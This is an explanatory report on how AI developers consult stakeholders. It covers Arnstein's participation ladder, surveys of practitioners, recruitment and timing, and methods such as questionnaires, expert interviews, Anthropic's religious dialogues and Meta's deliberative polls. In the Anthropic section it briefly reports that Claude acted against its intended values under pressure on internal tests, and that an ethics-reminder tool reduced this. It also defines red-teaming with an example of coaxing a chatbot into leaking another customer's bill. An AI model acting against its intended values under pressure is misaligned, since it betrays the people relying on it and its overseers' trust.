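# Stakeholder consultation in AI development: how it works, where it fails and whether it improves decisions

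## What stakeholder consultation means in AI development

Stakeholder consultation in AI development means asking people for their views on an AI system before an organisation decides how to build, release or run it. The organisation still makes the final decision. It may consult users, outside experts, its own staff, campaign groups or a sample of the public, through methods ranging from a one-off survey to a standing advisory board. City planners and government agencies consulted stakeholders for decades before software companies did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

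Suppose an electricity supplier has to decide whether to release a customer-support chatbot that can settle billing disputes and refuse customers more time to pay, without human involvement. *Guidance for Inclusive AI*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives a similar example in which a person does not realise that an AI is deciding whether to escalate a complaint or deny service. Many customers would like the chatbot because it answers at night, but it would wrongly refuse some of them. Call-centre staff might lose work, and those who stayed would handle the angriest cases. A debt-advice charity would have to deal with the consequences a month later. A child living in a cold flat after their household lost its dispute would also be affected, despite never having used the chatbot.

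All of these people are stakeholders, meaning they have an interest in the system. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) quotes a similar definition from an engineering standard, which covers any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. The child is also an affected non-user, someone who is affected by the system but neither operates nor buys it. Customers can complain or cancel, so a company hears from them even if it doesn't consult them. Affected non-users have no such channel, so the company may never learn how the system affects them unless someone asks.

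A supplier that asks the charity for its opinion and then decides for itself is consulting. If the supplier cannot release the chatbot until the charity agrees, or if the charity has a vote on the release, they share decision power. The practical difference is what happens when the charity says no. According to Partnership on AI, company-run exercises are normally consultation. The sponsor can end the exercise at any time and keeps control of what it collects, while participants may have little or no say over how the sponsor interprets or uses their input. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, argues that policy frameworks often fail to distinguish consultation from shared decision power, so "engaged stakeholders" can mean either.

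### User research, red-teaming and lobbying

People use the term "stakeholder consultation" in different ways. Partnership on AI counts market studies, usability tests and even the labelling of training data as "public engagement". These activities serve different purposes, and doing one does not mean a company has done the others.

User research tests how well a product works for the people who will use it. A tester tries the chatbot and reports that the button for disputing a bill is hard to find. Researchers do not normally ask the tester whether the chatbot should have the power to refuse an extension. Partnership on AI adds that such research tends to concentrate on existing or likely users and often starts when the design is largely finished.

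Red-teaming means paying or inviting people to make a system fail, for example by coaxing the chatbot into reading out a neighbour's bill. Red-teamers can show that the failure happens and how easily, but they usually have no mandate to decide how much of it is tolerable, and for whom.

Lobbyists, such as a trade association pressing a regulator or a charity pressing the supplier, choose their own issue and argue for a result, whereas in a consultation the organisation chooses the question and invites people to respond. The two can overlap in practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidance for managing AI risk, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), after a formal request for information, three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organisations contributed, including private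 companies, which could use the process to pursue their own interests. But everyone commented on the same drafts, and NIST put the feedback on its website, where rivals and critics could read it.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scheme for telling strong participation from weak comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the final plan.

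| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Govern and manage a programme | A Harlem council with an all-local board runs a metal foundry |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Outvote officials, or veto their plans | New Haven residents hold 11 of 21 board seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone | Philadelphia residents hold 5 of 11 seats and can hold up plans |
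| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials judge the advice | A few hand-picked residents sit on a public board |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions | Attitude surveys, neighbourhood meetings, public hearings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Listen | Providence officials explain playground sites in technical jargon |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Undergo correction of their own supposed faults | Housing officials use tenant groups for clean-up campaigns |
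| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names | Rubber-stamp advisory committees |

Consultation is on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, in the band she called tokenism. A company's advisory council, which can advise but not decide, would belong one rung higher, under placation. Shared decision power begins at the sixth rung. Arnstein objected that consultation alone "offers no assurance that citizen concerns and ideas will be taken into account". Her example of misuse is a meeting in New Haven, where officials had already written a grant proposal. They told 300 residents that the meeting itself was participation in planning, then took a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic. The residents later demanded control of the programme and eventually got the board majority shown in the table.

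Arnstein also reported a consultation that worked. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only ones nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents gained no vote, and Denver is on the same rung of the ladder as New Haven. The ladder therefore measures power but is a poor guide to whether a particular consultation improved a plan.

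She knew the ladder was crude, writing that it was "designed to be provocative" and that real programmes might need 150 rungs. It treats the powerful and the powerless as single blocs, although both groups are divided. It also leaves out the obstacles to gaining more power, including officials' racism and paternalism and the difficulty of organising a representative residents' group. With AI, the people affected can also be harder to identify. A neighbourhood's boundaries show roughly who its citizens are, but the eventual uses of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many products, are unclear. Kallina and colleagues list how involvement should change for these models as an open research question.

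Arnstein's ladder is nonetheless useful for describing software and AI projects. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles on software built with outside stakeholders, in which most projects gave those stakeholders no power over the core objectives. They also cite other researchers who placed academic AI projects on the ladder and found a similar pattern.

### The process in six steps

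A consultation that is meant to affect a decision has to get through six steps. For the electricity supplier they would look like this:

1. Frame the question. The supplier can ask whether a chatbot should refuse extensions at all, or only how politely the refusal should read. It also chooses which alternatives to mention.
2. Choose people. Current customers are easy to reach. People in debt to a previous supplier, and the others in their households, are not.
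3. Gather views, by survey, interview, workshop or open comment. A tick-box form cannot return an objection that its designer did not think of.
4. Synthesise. Somebody turns several hundred comments, many of them contradictory, into a few options or a recommendation. That person has a good deal of quiet influence.
5. Decide. A manager or committee releases the chatbot, changes it, delays it or drops it, and weighs the comments against cost, law and the launch date.
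6. Respond. The supplier tells the people it asked what it heard, what it did about it and why.

A mistake in one step of a consultation carries into the later steps. Arnstein described repeated surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds. The mothers had answered without knowing their options, and assumed that a small request had the best chance. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds much lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. Counting the answers more carefully could not have fixed this, because the mistake was in the first step.

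Published guidance covers these steps unevenly. Partnership on AI offers a five-part planning process, and the first four parts are preparation: understanding everyone's incentives and risks, identifying who should take part, checking the organisation's capacity, and defining the relationship with participants. The fifth covers both using what people said and being accountable for it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists desired outcomes, covers more of the middle of the process, with policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" outside feedback. It has no equivalent for the last step, so an organisation could meet every outcome on the list and never tell its contributors what became of their comments.

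### Five claimed benefits

To establish what consultation is supposed to achieve, Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including intergovernmental bodies such as the OECD, government bodies and civil society groups. They excluded companies' own guidance because they wanted to compare what non-commercial organisations hope for with what companies do. They found 15 recurring reasons for involving stakeholders and grouped them into five benefits.

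The most widely supported arguments for consultation were that it rebalances decision power and that it provides detailed knowledge of context, each backed by 26 of the 29 organisations. The argument about power is that the people who design AI systems are a narrow group, and that those who live with the results should help decide what gets built and for whom. The argument about context is that people who work or wait in the clinic or benefits office where a system will run have knowledge of the place that developers lack, and can say what an abstract principle such as fairness would require there.

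Twenty-two organisations named better anticipation of risk. People with different lives foresee different harms, and Kallina and colleagues also include in this category the discovery that two groups want incompatible things. Sixteen organisations named public understanding and trust. When outsiders can see into the process, they learn what a system can do and so how far to trust it. Fifteen named public scrutiny and monitoring, which ranges from independent audits to channels for people to report harm after release.

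These claims are of two kinds. Knowledge of context and anticipation of risk concern the quality of the decision. The test for both, at least in principle, is whether the supplier learned something that changed the chatbot and whether the change helped. Rebalanced power concerns legitimacy, meaning whether the people who must live with a decision have reason to accept how it was made. On that view, the household in the cold flat was owed a say even if it would have changed nothing. Trust also belongs mostly with legitimacy. Scrutiny concerns both, because an outside audit can find a fault that the company then fixes, and it also makes the company answerable to someone.

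The two kinds do not always occur together. A company may learn a lot from interviews without sharing any power, as the planners in Denver did. It may also win trust with a process that could not have changed the outcome, which critics call participation-washing. In the review, one of the two most common reasons for involving stakeholders is to transfer power, but consultation does not by itself do this if the organisation keeps the decision.

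The counts show how many organisations claim each benefit, but they are not evidence that it occurs. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners alongside the review and found mainly commercial motives.

### What rules and guidance ask for

Very little of this is compulsory. NIST's framework is voluntary, and organisations may use only the parts that suit them. It asks them to give end users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal outcomes, to keep taking in feedback after release, and to tell affected communities about incidents and errors. It asks them to consult those communities during risk assessments only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which lets each organisation decide when consultation is needed. The framework is also under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and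 inclusion, and to climate change. The clauses on outside feedback mention none of these, but a separate clause on demographically diverse teams seems more likely to be changed or removed.

Partnership on AI's non-binding guidance urges companies to begin consultation earlier, while they are still identifying the problem and could conclude that AI is the wrong solution. It also urges them to seek out atypical and marginalised users, whereas ordinary product research focuses on the average user.

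Although the European Union's AI Act is binding law, its provisions on stakeholder participation in AI design are voluntary. They appear in Article 95, "Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements", which lists stakeholder participation among the things such a code may promote. Recital 165, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that providers and, as appropriate, deployers should be "encouraged" to involve groups such as trade unions and consumer organisations "on a voluntary basis". These passages do not support the claim in the opinion piece on the OECD's site that the Act "requires stakeholder involvement". The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendments keep the basic approach and mainly move deadlines. AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the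 new start date for obligations on the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

Voluntary guidance can still gain some legal weight. Kallina and colleagues say that laws tend to state general aims, so companies turn to guidance for detail and for evidence to show an auditor. They also note that the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already require impact assessments, and they propose requiring developers to report in those assessments how they agreed a system's purpose with the people it affects. The GDPR comes closest to imposing a duty to consult. Under Article 35(9), an organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, "where appropriate".

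## Who is consulted, and at what stage

Law and guidance mostly leave organisations to decide whom they consult and when. Organisations usually start by listing possible stakeholders. The electricity supplier from the earlier example would list everyone with an interest in its chatbot, then cut the list to the people it has the time and money to consult.

### Mapping stakeholders

The length of the list depends on who counts as a stakeholder. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) trace the term to the management scholar R. Edward Freeman in 1984 and give a narrow and a wide definition. Under the narrow definition, stakeholders are the people whose support an organisation needs to exist. For the supplier, these are its customers, staff, investors and regulator. The wide definition covers anyone who can affect what the organisation is trying to do or be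 affected by its work, so it includes the child in the cold flat. In value-sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology, people like the child are called indirect stakeholders.

Ajmani and colleagues focus mainly on people who influence AI systems without dealing with them directly, and who are therefore easy to leave off a list. One example is Reddit's moderators, who made some 8,000 forums private in protest at the company's new data arrangements with AI firms. Mapping stakeholders gets harder as systems grow, and Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in a system that is open to the whole public.

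A team can also sort people by how much control they have over a system. *ECHO* (2025) separates active stakeholders, who shape what the system does, from passive ones, who are only affected by it. For a tool that screens job candidates, the executives who set the hiring criteria and the developers who build the model are active, while the applicants are passive.

Language models can now draft the list of stakeholders. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes a snowballing method that starts from standard roles such as data collectors and technical auditors, some based on NIST's framework. The model takes each role in turn and names other groups that the system significantly affects or that have influence over it. Those groups join the list, and the model repeats the exercise for each. For the supplier's chatbot, a model in the role of debt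 adviser might name landlords, and in the role of landlord it might name the council's housing office. This is a quick way to catch omissions, but it produces only roles that a model is likely to generate, and somebody still has to find the real people and ask them what they think.

The team then has to shorten the list. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) recommends counting only people who have something at risk, and draws on an older scheme that ranks stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to bring about the outcome one wants, legitimacy is roughly how far others accept a claim as proper, and urgency is how pressing and serious the claim is. A household about to lose its heating has an urgent claim but almost no power, so a team that ranks by power alone will leave it out and consult the supplier's largest investor, who probably has no urgent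 concern about a chatbot.

The subject of a consultation can also limit who is consulted. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports a study of a city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. The researchers chose municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations because these groups understood how such systems are governed and how they affect citizens. They left out the software's developers because the study focused mainly on the register. They also did not include citizens as a separate group, so the ombudsmen and organisations had to speak for them.

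### What each group can and cannot represent

A random sample of the public comes closest to showing what a whole population thinks. The organiser balances the sample to match the population on traits such as age and region. This makes it harder to accuse the company of choosing people who will agree with it. Random samples are bad at finding rare harms, though. If one customer in fifty asks the supplier for more time to pay, a panel of 100 customers will include about two of them. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, warns that people with little at stake can dilute the concerns of those whom a system affects most, and thinks that such exercises tend to stay abstract. One example is a series of forums run by Meta and Stanford, in which thousands of people around the world considered questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots.

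Young would start with the people a system is most likely to harm. They can point to specific things to change, but they do not represent everyone, and Young does not claim that they do. A household that was refused a payment extension can tell the supplier what happened in the following week, but not how many other households are in the same position or whether most customers would accept slower service in exchange for fewer wrong refusals. The approach is also hard to apply to a product that affects countless communities. Companies find it easier to consult users, who can help adapt an existing product, but Young points out that users then get few chances to question whether the product should exist.

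Working through organisations that speak for affected people is often a practical way to reach them. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examines how 37 AI projects recruited participants, and draws on interviews with five researchers about their own experience. Working through organisations was the most common strategy. The interviewees said that a good partner already had contacts, knowledge of the field and people's trust. A debt-advice charity also sees many cases, so it can notice patterns that no single household could.

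But a charity has its own priorities and is most familiar with the people who come to it for help. The charities that researchers reach are also not a random selection. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One made cold calls too, because keeping to existing contacts meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". Cold calls often fail, and another interviewee described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits without getting a single collaboration.

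Domain experts may know things about a setting that developers and users don't, but they are hard to recruit. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes work with 42 professionals in cancer radiotherapy, including 15 radiation oncologists. The oncologists had little time, and payment hardly mattered to them. Many thought AI would sideline or replace them, and at first they saw the research team as representatives of that threat. The team spent months helping with AI projects, expecting nothing in return, before it had enough trust to begin. These doctors were affected workers as well as experts, so they could speak about treatment and their own jobs, but not about what it is like to be a patient.

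Experts may also raise ethical concerns as well as technical ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. In one study, healthcare experts worried that commercial priorities such as speed to market conflicted with medical ethics and standards of patient care.

Staff are the easiest people to consult, and companies sometimes use them as stand-ins for outsiders. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who recruited coworkers from the same background as the group the team wanted to understand. The practitioner admitted that technology company employees might not be typical of that group, but thought they could still catch the obvious mistakes.

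That seems a fair description of what staff can do, but they are a less reliable guide to the public's values. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues that compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of the US population. The public gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy, while practitioners were more inclined to put fairness ahead of performance. A company that asked only its staff would therefore have misjudged the public's priorities.

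Delgado and colleagues also describe projects that took the use of stand-ins further. Teachers played children to help design a robot, and trained actors played patients for a health-counselling bot. Delgado and colleagues object that members of a group differ from one another, and that stand-ins are especially risky for questions about values or fairness. A teacher can say when a class tends to lose interest, but designers would need to ask a child whether they would mind a robot recording them.

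### Whom companies involve in practice

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 practitioners and asked most of the questions about one system each person had worked on, so that respondents would report what had happened rather than what they thought should happen. Ten respondents then gave interviews of about an hour or more.

Respondents most often involved typical end users (58%). The next most common outside group was domain experts (23%). Only 4% (about five respondents) involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Similarly, 11% (about 14 respondents) involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected people who didn't use it.

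The reasons respondents gave for involving stakeholders fit this pattern. The most common was to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), and 48% wanted to make the system easier to use. Only 11% wanted to give some control to the people the system affects, one of the benefits that guidance most often claims for consultation. Developers (44%), senior executives (35%) and lawyers (35%) had the most say over how far the involvement went. Ethics staff had a say in 14% of cases.

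Kallina and colleagues also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it. They found no significant difference for users, affected non-users or the public, and concluded that developers rarely involve communities without a commercial link, even when they expect to affect them. The percentages support the claim that involvement is rare, but the test is weaker evidence for the conclusion because, with five or 14 cases, it could easily have missed a real difference.

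The sample has other limits. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so the team used related filters and screening questions. Of all respondents, 84% lived in Europe, 82% were men, and more than three-quarters had worked on AI for three years or less. About two-thirds of the systems were for internal use at the respondent's employer or at a client, so the survey describes ordinary commercial software better than the work of the few companies that build the largest models. The recruitment notice also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who care about it, so the true figures may be lower.

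Some older evidence from AI labs comes from *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at commercial AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside specialists. By consulting people outside the company, the interviewees generally meant consulting domain experts, and two said that experts often take the place of laypeople. Most did not feel able to report on their own company's practices, though many had joined the study because they were interested in participation. They also described participation work as scattered, with no clear owner and little reward for those who did it.

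Companies have involved users more since around the launch of ChatGPT. Deng and colleagues found little evidence before 2022 that companies involved users in work on fairness, safety and similar concerns. Studies published since 2023 describe users taking part in tests, audits and red-teaming, and teams including customers' reports of problems in formal reviews. Most of this contact is still indirect, through user researchers or other staff who deal with customers. The increase is among users, so it is consistent with the low figures for the public and for affected non-users.

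Academic projects are not much more open in choosing who takes part. In the review that Kallina and colleagues cite, Delgado and colleagues found that project leaders chose the participants in 74 of 80 research projects. Only six projects used established relationships with a community to help decide who should join.

Kim and colleagues found that projects mostly recruited the people who would use a system to make decisions, or those who labelled its data. One project left patients out of the design of a tool for healthcare workers, partly because patients had a less direct relationship to the tool. One interviewee had left out a group because the approvals might have added years to the study, but regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

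### When the contact happens

In Kallina and colleagues' survey, the most common ways of involving outsiders were testing prototypes (42%) and usability testing (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees said most outside involvement came late, once there was something to show. None of the ten had worked out a system's objectives with its users or affected non-users. Nearly all said their own management or a client had set the objectives, although three had used outside opinions to check whether an objective was worth pursuing.

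For the supplier, this would mean showing customers a chatbot that already had the power to refuse extensions. Customers could still persuade the supplier to soften the wording or move the dispute button, but probably not to remove that power.

Delgado and colleagues found much the same in 80 research projects. All of them let participants influence the user interface, but only eight involved them in order to shape the system's scope or purpose. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to find out what people wanted, 57 did so only once.

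None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. Delgado and colleagues say this is because they were AI projects from the start. A team that consulted people early and dropped the idea would probably never have written a paper about designing an AI system, so the review cannot show how often early consultation stops a project.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer collection, seems to show the opposite pattern. It catalogues 131 participatory AI initiatives from around the world and records the stages at which people took part. An initiative could count at more than one stage. Participation was most common in problem formulation, when a team decides what the system is for, with 85 initiatives, followed by governance with 72 and evaluation with 57. Few initiatives involved people in the core technical work, with 16 doing so at model training and nine at model development.

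The difference comes largely from what each study counts. Mushkani includes an initiative only if public documents show some way for affected people, community representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. Much of the activity in Kallina and colleagues' survey was probably user testing without such influence, and a company that did only that would not appear in Mushkani's atlas.

The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, which universities and non-profits most often lead. A company that consults people early but privately leaves no documents to find. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. The searches mainly used English- and German-language sources, and four countries account for 71 of the 131 entries.

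The timing differed again in the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues collected, where most participation took place while teams were building datasets or after they had deployed the system. But Kim and colleagues deliberately included projects in which people took part as labour, for example by labelling data.

| Study | What it covers | What counts as taking part | When most of it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
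| Kallina and colleagues | 130 practitioners, mostly in Europe | Any involvement, including usability tests | Prototype and usability testing |
| Delgado and colleagues | 80 research papers | Participatory methods used to design AI | After the scope and purpose are set, usually once |
| Kim and colleagues | 37 AI projects | A wide range, including data labelling | Dataset building, deployment and monitoring |
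| Mushkani | 131 initiatives, mostly public and civic | Documented influence over decisions | Problem formulation, governance and evaluation |

The survey is the better guide to what companies normally do, and Deng and colleagues' review also found that companies typically involve users after a product's core features are final. The atlas is better evidence that early involvement is possible. Mushkani gave 98 of its entries the top grade for evidence, so the collection does not rest mainly on vague claims. But most of those initiatives did not have a commercial launch date to meet.

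### Consulting early or waiting

The argument for consulting early is that the most important decisions are made early. Before the supplier has settled on an objective, the debt charity can argue that no chatbot should be able to refuse an extension. Six months later, accepting that argument would mean throwing away finished work, and the charity would have to make its case in front of the people who did that work.

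A researcher interviewed by Kim and colleagues described a collaboration with a non-profit whose chief executive was enthusiastic at the start. It broke down just before deployment, and the algorithm was never used. The researcher thought it might have helped to bring the non-profit into far more of the meetings, including the technical ones. This is a single case, told only from the researcher's side.

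Companies' most common reason for waiting to consult people is cost. Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that companies need to invest in real participation before they want anything from the participants, and that few of their coworkers had the skills for it. One interviewee was interested in doing more but ranked it below other work, such as making language models truthful. Kim and colleagues' interviewees said that community organisations need to be paid for staff and coordination as well as for participants' time.

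These are good reasons to consult fewer people but weaker reasons to consult them late, because ten interviews cost about the same in the first month as in the tenth. The cost rises if the company wants the same people to stay involved throughout. One practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, and defended this as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree in some cases, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one.

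Speed is a stronger objection. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023), a longer version of Groves and colleagues' paper, describes Microsoft and Google shortening product cycles that were already fast. Some of the staff who might have run consultations were also leaving. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023. A company on that schedule cannot spend months earning oncologists' trust for each new product, but it could maintain a relationship with them between products. Kim and colleagues' interviewees favoured long-term partnerships partly because one partnership can support several projects.

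The evidence on secrecy is weaker. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that publishing details of a participatory method could give away intellectual property, and others worried about their company's reputation. Those are reasons not to report a consultation afterwards. A company might understandably also want to keep an unreleased product secret, but that is a different concern.

Secrecy probably affects who is consulted as well as when. Staff and a few paid experts can sign confidentiality agreements, but a company can hardly expect a thousand randomly chosen people to keep a secret. That leaves the staff and experts, who are worst placed to speak for the public. Sometimes the company can avoid this problem by asking about the situation instead of the product. For example, a supplier can keep its chatbot secret and still ask customers how they feel about a machine refusing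 them more time to pay.

People may also find it hard to judge something that does not exist yet. Groves and colleagues' interviewees said feedback was much clearer when it concerned a concrete product with clear goals. One recalled a session in which members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company did not find it useful. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, whose eventual uses are unclear.

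Researchers can use stories to make an imaginary product more concrete. In workshops described in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026), members of the public, including students, priests and retirees, completed stories about waking up to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. Such stories can show what people hope for and fear, but they are a poor guide to whether anyone will find the dispute button. The supplier needs a prototype to test that.

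Companies also have a reason to wait that they are less likely to give in public, which is that stakeholders may tell them things they don't want to hear. Eight of Kallina and colleagues' ten interviewees said that stakeholders' input could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues personally believed the system should do. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and management's response dealt only with bad publicity. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees had to go back to participants and "get a different answer". Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is. But a company that waits until it has a prototype will mostly hear about details such as buttons, and unwelcome answers about those are much easier to accept than unwelcome answers about the whole product.

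The reasons for waiting apply much more to some questions than to others. Customers cannot say whether a refusal message is clear until they have read it. But the debt charity already knows what happens to people when a call-centre worker refuses them more time to pay, and it could tell the supplier before coding begins.

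## How views are gathered

After choosing whom to consult, the electricity supplier has to decide how to ask them. It could send customers a questionnaire, interview advisers at the debt charity, meet privately with consumer groups, or bring a sample of customers together for a weekend to discuss the chatbot. A questionnaire would show how many customers object to automated refusals. The advisers could explain what happens to a household after a refusal, which more questionnaires would not reveal.

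| Format | What goes in | What comes out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey or ranking | Fixed questions to many people, who answer alone | Percentages or an ordered list | The wording shapes the answers, and people can approve of everything |
| Expert interview | Open questions to a few specialists | Explanations and specific warnings | Experts may share the same assumptions and interests |
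| Closed dialogue | Private discussion with groups the company chose | Ideas and arguments, often unpublished | The company picks the guests and the topic, and outsiders cannot check what it heard |
| Deliberation | Information and group discussion for a sample of the public | Opinions before and after, with some of the reasons | The briefing or a few speakers can sway the group |

### Surveys and rankings

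A survey is usually the cheapest way to hear from many people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* summarises a survey of more than a thousand people about AI agents, which are systems that make bookings, payments and other transactions for a user. About eight in ten preferred agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if this made the agents slower.

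The words "even if this made the agents slower" make the result much more useful. People who hear about a safeguard but not its drawbacks will usually want it, and the company doesn't learn what they would give up for it. For example, in its *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), the British research foundation Nesta asked 144 people to rate five possible benefits of an AI tool for government, and at least 74% called each one important. When Nesta asked them to choose up to three of six safeguards, human oversight was the clear favourite, chosen by 85%. One participant worried about how Nesta would interpret the result: "I wouldn't want anyone to think the others are not important."

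Rankings force a similar choice, and OpenAI has used one to collect public views on how its models should answer. But the organizers write the list of options, and a ranking cannot show that people dislike all of them.

### Expert interviews

Interviews are more useful than questionnaires when an organisation does not yet know what to ask. A debt adviser might tell the supplier that people in arrears often stop reading its messages, so a refusal sent by text could go unseen for weeks. A questionnaire would probably not have offered that as an answer. But five advisers cannot tell the supplier how often this happens. They may also share the same training or stake in the outcome, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

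Experts often prepare the material used in other forms of consultation. Nesta's *The AI Social Readiness process* describes how an independent AI expert first checks a tool against a standard list of risks. Nesta then uses the assessment to script videos for the public. The 144 participants could raise any concern in discussion, but they rated only seven risks, so the percentages cover only those seven.

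### Anthropic's closed dialogues

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, held private discussions about how to give an AI a good character. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) says the first round involved scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hoped the discussions would inform both the behaviours it tests for and Claude's constitution, the written set of values it uses in training.

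Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes two of the meetings. About 15 religious thinkers attended the first, in late March. The second, in late April, included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, got an invitation through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked for names.

In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to betray their own values. This led Anthropic to experiment with a tool that Claude could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often called it just before a consequential action. When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour (roughly, acting against its intended values) fell markedly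 on several internal tests.

The announcement gives no figures, and Anthropic had not yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing to reflect. Testing a tool that returned a neutral message would help to do this. If Claude behaved just as well with the neutral message, the benefit would come from the pause, and the ethical content would matter little. In May 2026 Anthropic said it would share more results soon. The experiment is still a good example of what a dialogue can produce, because a survey of Claude's users would almost certainly not have led to it.

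Critics question whether the dialogues hold the company to account. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, told Scientific American that it may be better to judge what companies do, and the incentives behind it, than to guess whether executives mean what they say. She also worries that religious language makes the debate more tribal. Green thinks Anthropic was sincere and points out that religious thinkers would have noticed if it wasn't. But Green recalled that people in the meeting did not know what to do with the information once they had it.

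An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, argues that Anthropic asked how to form Claude's character but did not ask as seriously what Claude's users should still be able to do for themselves. Its author asked Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, and Clark said the company had not measured this. Guests could presumably have brought up users' abilities themselves, but a company that invites people to discuss Claude's character will mostly hear about that topic.

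### Deliberative polling, step by step

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed deliberative polling to find out what a cross-section of the public would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it. Meta used the method for three Community Forums, on harm and safety in the metaverse in 2022, chatbots in October 2023 and AI agents in October 2024.

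Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe the 2023 forum, which ran like this:

1. Sample. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. Stanford invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. In the end 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 completed the control surveys.
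2. First survey. Both groups gave their opinions before anyone saw a briefing.
3. Briefing. Participants received 38 proposals, with background and arguments for and against. An advisory committee had checked the material.
4. Small groups. Participants met by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet members and stepped in if someone was rude.
5. Expert questions. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone.
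6. Second survey. Participants answered the same questions again, and so did the control group, which had seen no briefing and joined no discussion.

The control group accounts for people changing their answers even when nothing has happened in between. It cannot correct for who volunteers, since both groups came from people who had said they were interested. Only 9.4% of the people YouGov interviewed went on to take part. The researchers weighted the results by age, gender and education, and call the participants highly representative. But about 60% had already used ChatGPT or a similar tool less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which suggests they were unusually keen on AI.

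The results also show how much depends on the exact proposal. These are the shares of American participants who favoured letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations to improve their experience:

| Condition in the proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| If the user is informed | 67.2% | 74.5% |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete the history | 67.3% | 78.0% |

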